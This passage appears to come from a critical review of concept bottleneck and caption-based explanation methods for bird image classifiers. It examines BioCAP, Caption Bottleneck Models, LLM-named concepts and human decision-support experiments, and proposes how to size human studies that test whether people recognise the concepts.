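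People share habits too, but that matters less for this question. If nearly everyone calls a rufous belly "brown", then people recognise the concept as "brown", even if a field guide uses another word. Two models agreeing on "rufous" wouldn't tell us whether an ordinary person would notice anything in the photographs worth naming.

### Describing what birds are doing

Choi and colleagues found concepts that included states such as an aircraft "landing" or "flying", so these methods can in principle find actions. Zhang and colleagues looked at bird actions with BioCAP, a version of CLIP trained on about ten million photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. Its training text included species names and captions written by a multimodal model, InternVL3.

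The captions mostly described appearance. InternVL3 was given the species' name, sample captions and, where available, a Wikipedia description with behaviour removed, and was told to concentrate on anatomy. Like CUB's human captions, they could still mention an action, such as a white-eared honeyeater "perched on a branch".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BioCAP had learned about actions by plotting the lists of numbers it produced for photographs of birds. The photographs showed three species, including red-winged blackbirds and brown-headed cowbirds, and were labelled as perching, flying or standing. BioCAP separated these actions within each species, whereas BioCLIP, an earlier model trained without captions, separated only the species. They made the plot with t-SNE, which reduces the lists to two dimensions and can make groups look more distinct than they are. Birds also tend to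 perch and stand in different places, so BioCAP may have separated branches from open ground instead of one posture from another.

A search test gives a more exact comparison. Each model ranked wildlife photographs by how well they matched a written description, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Appearance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.8 | 32.9 |
| SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP | 34.6 | 37.2 |
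| BioCLIP (no captions) | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| BioCAP (with captions) | 37.1 | 33.6 |

The captions made BioCAP the best of these models on appearance. On behaviour, it did much better than BioCLIP but only slightly better than CLIP, the model its training started from, and it did worse than SigLIP. We would expect this because the captions seldom mention behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues had people compare captions for 200 photographs, each with three captions written using different instructions. Two evaluators judged every photograph and chose the best caption on four criteria, one of which was whether the description was visible in the picture. On that criterion, they preferred the full method's caption 82.4% of the time. The extra instructions therefore helped, but the best of three captions can still be wrong. The photographs also came from 200 different taxonomic classes, and all birds belong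 to one class, Aves, so at most one photograph can have shown a bird. The evaluation therefore provides almost no evidence about bird captions. None of its criteria concerned actions.

### Captions as the bottleneck

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use the captions themselves in place of concept values. A multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, writes five captions for each photograph, with different amounts of randomness so that they vary. A program deletes the names of species and of larger groups. A text classifier then scores the possible species for each caption, and the average of these scores determines the final prediction. Using only the captions, the classifier correctly identified the species in 76.9% of CUB's test photographs.

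To find the phrases that matter, the researchers delete a phrase $w$ from a caption $c$ and measure how far the score $z_y$ for the right species $y$ falls:

$$\Delta(w) = \max\big(0,\ z_y(c) - z_y(c \text{ without } w)\big).$$

They group similar phrases and rank the groups by their total effect. The concepts are phrases from the captions, so they don't need to be named separately.

Cagliyan and colleagues say this design rules out leakage, because the classifier receives only words and cannot influence how Qwen3-VL writes. A person can read everything the classifier uses. But Qwen3-VL might recognise a species and describe what such birds usually look like, including parts that the photograph doesn't show. Deleting the species' name from the caption would not prevent this. The captions identify the species far more often than the workers' labels for 112 attributes, which do so 37.5% of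 the time. This may be because sentences hold more detail, or because some of that detail comes from Qwen3-VL's training and not the photograph. Captions for altered birds, such as the blue jays with yellow crowns in *SUB*, would help to show which explanation is right.

The study's measures of concept quality cannot settle this. For one of them, GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase was associated with its species and accepted 92%. It judged the phrases without the photographs, so a common belief about a species would pass even if it were false for the bird pictured. LaBo's phrase about where arctic terns breed would probably pass too.

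In another test, called human intervention, a program rather than a person changed the captions. For the 20 species that the classifier most often got wrong, the program added the right species' top phrase to each caption. This raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%, so the classifier evidently responds to these phrases. A real user would not know the right species in advance and would have to decide from the photograph whether the phrase was true.

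### What human sample would be enough

In Mechanistic CBM, GPT-4.1 names a concept, labels photographs for it and supplies the standard for judging the result. A name could pass through all these steps without a person recognising the concept. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts' names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", GPT-4.1 still produced labels that supported a working classifier. With about ten or more concepts per decision, this classifier was roughly as accurate as the one with real names.

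Still, these models learned their words from people, so a name like "black mask across eyes" is at least understandable, and anyone can check it against a photograph. GPT-4.1's labels also partly agreed with those of CUB's workers, so they are not arbitrary. But on Shapes3D, LLaVA failed at colours and shapes that any person could name, so a model's judgement is a poor guide to what people find easy to see.

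A small human study would be enough to test the model's names for the concepts. Participants should be people other than the researchers, and they should see a concept's photographs before any name. Some of these photographs should have intermediate values for the concept, because the five or ten with the highest values may look more alike than the rest. Participants could first describe what the photographs have in common, then choose between the model's name and three names from similar concepts. Some trials should use random photographs, as in the BotCL study, to measure how often people find a pattern that isn't there.

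Ten people per concept would give a usable answer. Someone who recognises no concept in the photographs and guesses from four names will be right 25% of the time. If a concept passes when at least six of the ten people choose correctly, it has about a 2% chance of passing through guessing alone. A concept that 70% of people can identify will pass 85% of the time. Testing a random sample of 100 of Mechanistic CBM's 278 concepts would estimate the share that pass to within about eight percentage points. This would require 1,000 answers, compared with the 600 that Wang and colleagues collected for BotCL's 20 concepts.

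The model's labels need checking on a separate sample, because people may recognise a concept that the model often labels wrongly. Three people could each judge the same 1,000 pairs of photographs and concept names, spread over many concepts, half of which the model had marked present and half absent. Their majority answers would show how often each kind of label was wrong, to within about four or five percentage points, and the agreement between the three would show how much of the error came from the model. For actions, the sample should include birds perching, standing and flying against similar backgrounds, so that nobody could guess the action from the branch or the sky.

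## Whether concepts people can recognise help them decide

A test like that would show whether people recognise a concept, but not whether recognising it helps them judge or correct the classifier's answer. Few researchers have tested the latter. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, one on emails and one on sparrows, with 705 people in total. They compared people who saw a model's concepts with people who saw only its answer or had no help.

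### Two tasks and four kinds of support

Each participant sorted ten items into two classes. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged whether photographs from CUB showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, after looking at three example photographs of each. The researchers put every participant in one of four groups:

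- *No support*: only the email or photograph.
- *Label only*: the model's answer as well.
- *Concepts*: the model's answer and six boxes, one for each concept, coloured blue if the model had detected it and grey if it had not.
- *Interactive concepts*: the same boxes, which participants could click to switch a concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed.

For every participant, the model was right about eight items and wrong about two, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. Participants also rated their confidence, and those with a model answered eight questions about how much they trusted it. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right.

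The bird model is a small concept bottleneck model. Six separate detectors turn CLIP's numbers for the photograph into concept values between −1 and 1, and a weighted sum of these values determines the predicted species. In an invented example, the sum is −0.7, so the model's answer is Le Conte's sparrow. "Striped chest" has a weight of 1 and a value of −0.4, so its box is grey. If a user sees stripes and clicks the box, the value becomes 1, the sum rises by 1.4 to 0.7, and the answer changes to Savannah sparrow.

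A click always sets the value to 1 or −1, however low the model's confidence was, and a second click restores the original value. The boxes show only whether a value is positive or negative, so two photographs with identical boxes can get different answers. Participants therefore could not fully check the model's reasoning, even if they recognised every concept.

### Six concepts chosen to be easy to see

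Bogani and colleagues started from the usual 112 attributes and kept those whose class-level labels differ between the two sparrows. They then dropped attributes that people might disagree about, such as the main colour of the body, and chose three for each species. They renamed most of these and gave participants a definition of each, with a picture of the part it refers to. They used only photographs in which all the relevant parts were visible, and checked their concept labels by hand.

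Each of these steps removes a reason people might fail to recognise a concept. When two of the researchers independently labelled the chosen photographs, they agreed on 90% of the labels, compared with 74% for the emails. They had chosen the concepts themselves, so other people might agree less, but these six concepts would probably pass most of the naming tests described earlier. The bird study therefore measures how useful easily recognised concepts are, but not how much of that usefulness depends on recognition, because no group received concepts that were hard to recognise.

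The new names created a different problem. The table's last column gives the share of 59 test photographs for which each detector matched the class-level label, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| CUB attribute | Name shown to participants | Species it suggests | Detector correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buff nape | Warm-coloured eyebrow | Le Conte's | 39 |
| Buff breast | Warm-coloured chest | Le Conte's | 75 |
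| Solid belly | Plain sides | Le Conte's | 71 |
| Brown crown | Crested head | Savannah | 49 |
| White throat | White throat | Savannah | 80 |
| Striped breast | Striped chest | Savannah | 56 |

The two concepts whose meaning changed most confused the nape, which is the back of the neck, with the eyebrow, and a brown crown with a crest. Participants could look for a crest, but the box came from a detector trained on labels for brown crowns. The model also detected these two concepts worst, at or below the 50% expected from guessing. The boxes in the experiment were more accurate than these figures suggest, at least for photographs on which the model named the right species. None of those photographs had more than two wrong boxes out of six, judged by the definitions that participants saw.

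Six is also far fewer concepts than most bird models use. Bogani and colleagues kept the number low to avoid overloading people, citing *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), which tested explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts to describe photographs of scenes. Participants given 32 concepts judged only five photographs instead of ten, because judging all ten had proved too long and overwhelming. A classifier could hardly distinguish all 200 CUB species with six concepts, so its users would have a harder task than the people in the sparrow study.

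### How much the concepts helped

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group. The three approximate figures are derived from the other sparrow columns, and rounding could make them wrong by four or five points.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
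| Concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Interactive concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

On the sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the group with no support, and the label-only group did not. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models improved accuracy and that the label alone did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, and this is the comparison that tests whether concepts add anything to the label. The label alone multiplied the odds of a right answer by almost the same amount for emails (1.44) and sparrows (1.42), but only the email effect was significant because the sparrow estimate was less precise.

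Interactive concepts raised the odds by about a further 39% over the label alone. The margin of error runs from a slight reduction to a doubling, so it is unclear whether the concepts added anything. People with the concepts also scored only two or three points higher than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

As the last two columns show, the concepts in the sparrow study mostly went with greater acceptance of the model's correct answers, although recognisable concepts are supposed to help people catch its mistakes. When the model was wrong, people with fixed boxes were right about half the time, no better than people who saw only the label and apparently worse than people with no model at all. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the email study, where the concepts were harder to agree on, people with fixed boxes resisted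 the model's mistakes better than the label-only group (68% against 55%).

Changing concepts seems to have helped participants identify the sparrows. They changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they could evidently see many of the features. They chose the right species for 88% of the photographs on which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the corresponding figures were 82% and 83%.

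About a third of the people with interactive concepts never clicked on anything. Excluding these people raises the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, which is significantly better than the label-only group. This comparison is not quite fair, because people who click may be more careful, and the researchers could not similarly remove the less careful people from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues reply that removing the non-clickers made no such difference in the email study. A better argument that interaction helps is that people who clicked tended to do better on the photographs where they changed something than on those where they didn't. But people may click mainly when a feature is easy to see, and such photographs would be easier to classify anyway.

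People given interactive concepts were also slightly more confident about the sparrows than people with no support (a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). The concepts did not increase trust in the model. Those who clicked were less likely than the label-only group to agree that the system could do better than a novice, which is reasonable if they had just been correcting it.

In the sparrow study, the researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants, mostly for failing an attention check. In the no-support group, 130 people failed it, more than half the group, so those who remained may have been unusually careful. That would make the model's help look smaller than it was.

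Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. The evidence for the first two conditions comes from comparing the emails with the sparrows, which differ in both respects at once. The overall gains from concepts were also similar, at seven points over unaided accuracy for emails and nine or ten for sparrows.

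*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also tested whether correcting concepts helps people. According to Bogani and colleagues, results from laypeople playing Blackjack gave some evidence that it does, particularly when the model was often wrong. But that study had only 13 people in each condition, and none of them worked without a model.

### What bird experts preferred

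Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, asked experts which explanations they found useful. Their method, CoReX, explains a trained network's decisions by which concepts are present and how they are arranged. It finds the parts of the network that contributed most to a decision, marks where each one responds in the picture, and records how these regions lie relative to one another. A program then searches for logical rules that reproduce the network's decisions. For example, one rule classifies an object as a teapot rather than a vase if its spout is to the right of its handle, which works for teapots that face right.

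The arrangement of features matters when two classes share the same ones. One of the tests used pictures of faces, some normal and some with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Anybody can recognise an eye or a mouth, but both kinds of picture contain them, so a list of features cannot separate the two. The same could happen with two invented bird species that both have a dark eye and a white stripe, if the stripe is above the eye in one and below it in the other. CUB's attributes mostly describe one part at a time. A few describe relations, such as a bill shorter than the head, but most differences in arrangement would be lost.

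For the expert study, the researchers trained networks to separate Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows, and Brewer's and rusty blackbirds from red-winged and tricolored blackbirds. The four raters were three people with experience in identifying or counting birds and a professional bird photographer. They saw four kinds of explanation for a classified bird: a heat map, a rule in words, the two combined, and an official description of the species. They ranked these by how useful they were for telling the species apart, considering whether each one emphasised relevant features and helped them understand the classification.

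The raters preferred the combined explanations and the official descriptions to a heat map or a rule alone. But a combined explanation includes both the heat map and the rule, so it could hardly be less informative than either one. The official descriptions also ranked highly, although they contain no information about the network. The raters seem to have favoured good descriptions of the birds, whether or not these explained the classifier's decision.

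Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.70 among the raters for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds. With four raters, the blackbird rankings are little more than individual opinions. Finzel and colleagues also did not ask anyone to use an explanation to identify a bird or find a mistake. Their study is evidence of what experts prefer, but its design cannot show whether the relations themselves caused those preferences.

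Other people who use bird identification tools have complained about concepts that are recognisable but unhelpful. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), participants found the concepts they saw too generic, and one said that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet." They liked explanations divided into body parts, and one thought these would let people check the model's output more thoroughly. But they tended to prefer boxes drawn around the parts in their own photograph to a list of part names.

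### Why the help might be small

Concepts may add little to a model's answer because they are wrong, because people ignore them, or because people already see the features without help. The sparrow study gives some evidence on each explanation but cannot fully separate them.

Some of the boxes were wrong. Bogani and colleagues checked whether these errors made people reject the model's answer when it had named the right species. With fixed boxes, each extra error multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by about 0.72, which would lower an accuracy of 90% to about 87%, but this effect was not significant by itself. With interactive boxes, errors had no clear effect. The difference between the two groups was just significant. The researchers did not deliberately vary the number of errors, so they could not measure how much better people would do with perfect concepts. They also did not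 check whether the detectors used the right parts of the photographs, which a user cannot tell from a coloured box.

Clicks are direct evidence of whether people ignored the concepts, but only for the interactive groups. People in those groups who clicked at least once corrected roughly half of the errors in the sparrow photographs, so they were paying attention. The third who never clicked may have ignored the boxes, or read them and seen no reason to change anything. There is no record of whether people with fixed boxes paid attention to them.

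How much people could have seen for themselves is the hardest thing to judge. People who had only the example photographs got 73% of the answers right, so they could see some differences without help. But only the two concept groups received a list of the features that suggest each species, with definitions and pictures. The list would help anyone who could see a striped chest but didn't know that it mattered. Some or all of these groups' gain over the others may have come from the list rather than from what the model detected in each photograph.

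*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) describes a test in which participants classify 20 birds using only words generated by a program, without seeing the photographs. A right answer can come only from the words or a lucky guess. The birds belong to five species that share some features and differ in others. Two species are yellow and three have black wings, but only one has a red crest. The test measures how much people can learn about a bird from the words, but real users normally have the photograph too, and the words may add nothing to it.

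Adding two groups to the sparrow study would have separated the explanations better. One would get the list of features and the model's label, but no boxes. If this group did as well as the concept groups, people needed only to know which features to look for. The other would get hand-corrected boxes. If this group did much better than the group with the model's own boxes, the detectors' errors were the main problem. If it did no better, people were either ignoring the boxes or seeing the features anyway, and researchers could use clicks to help tell which.
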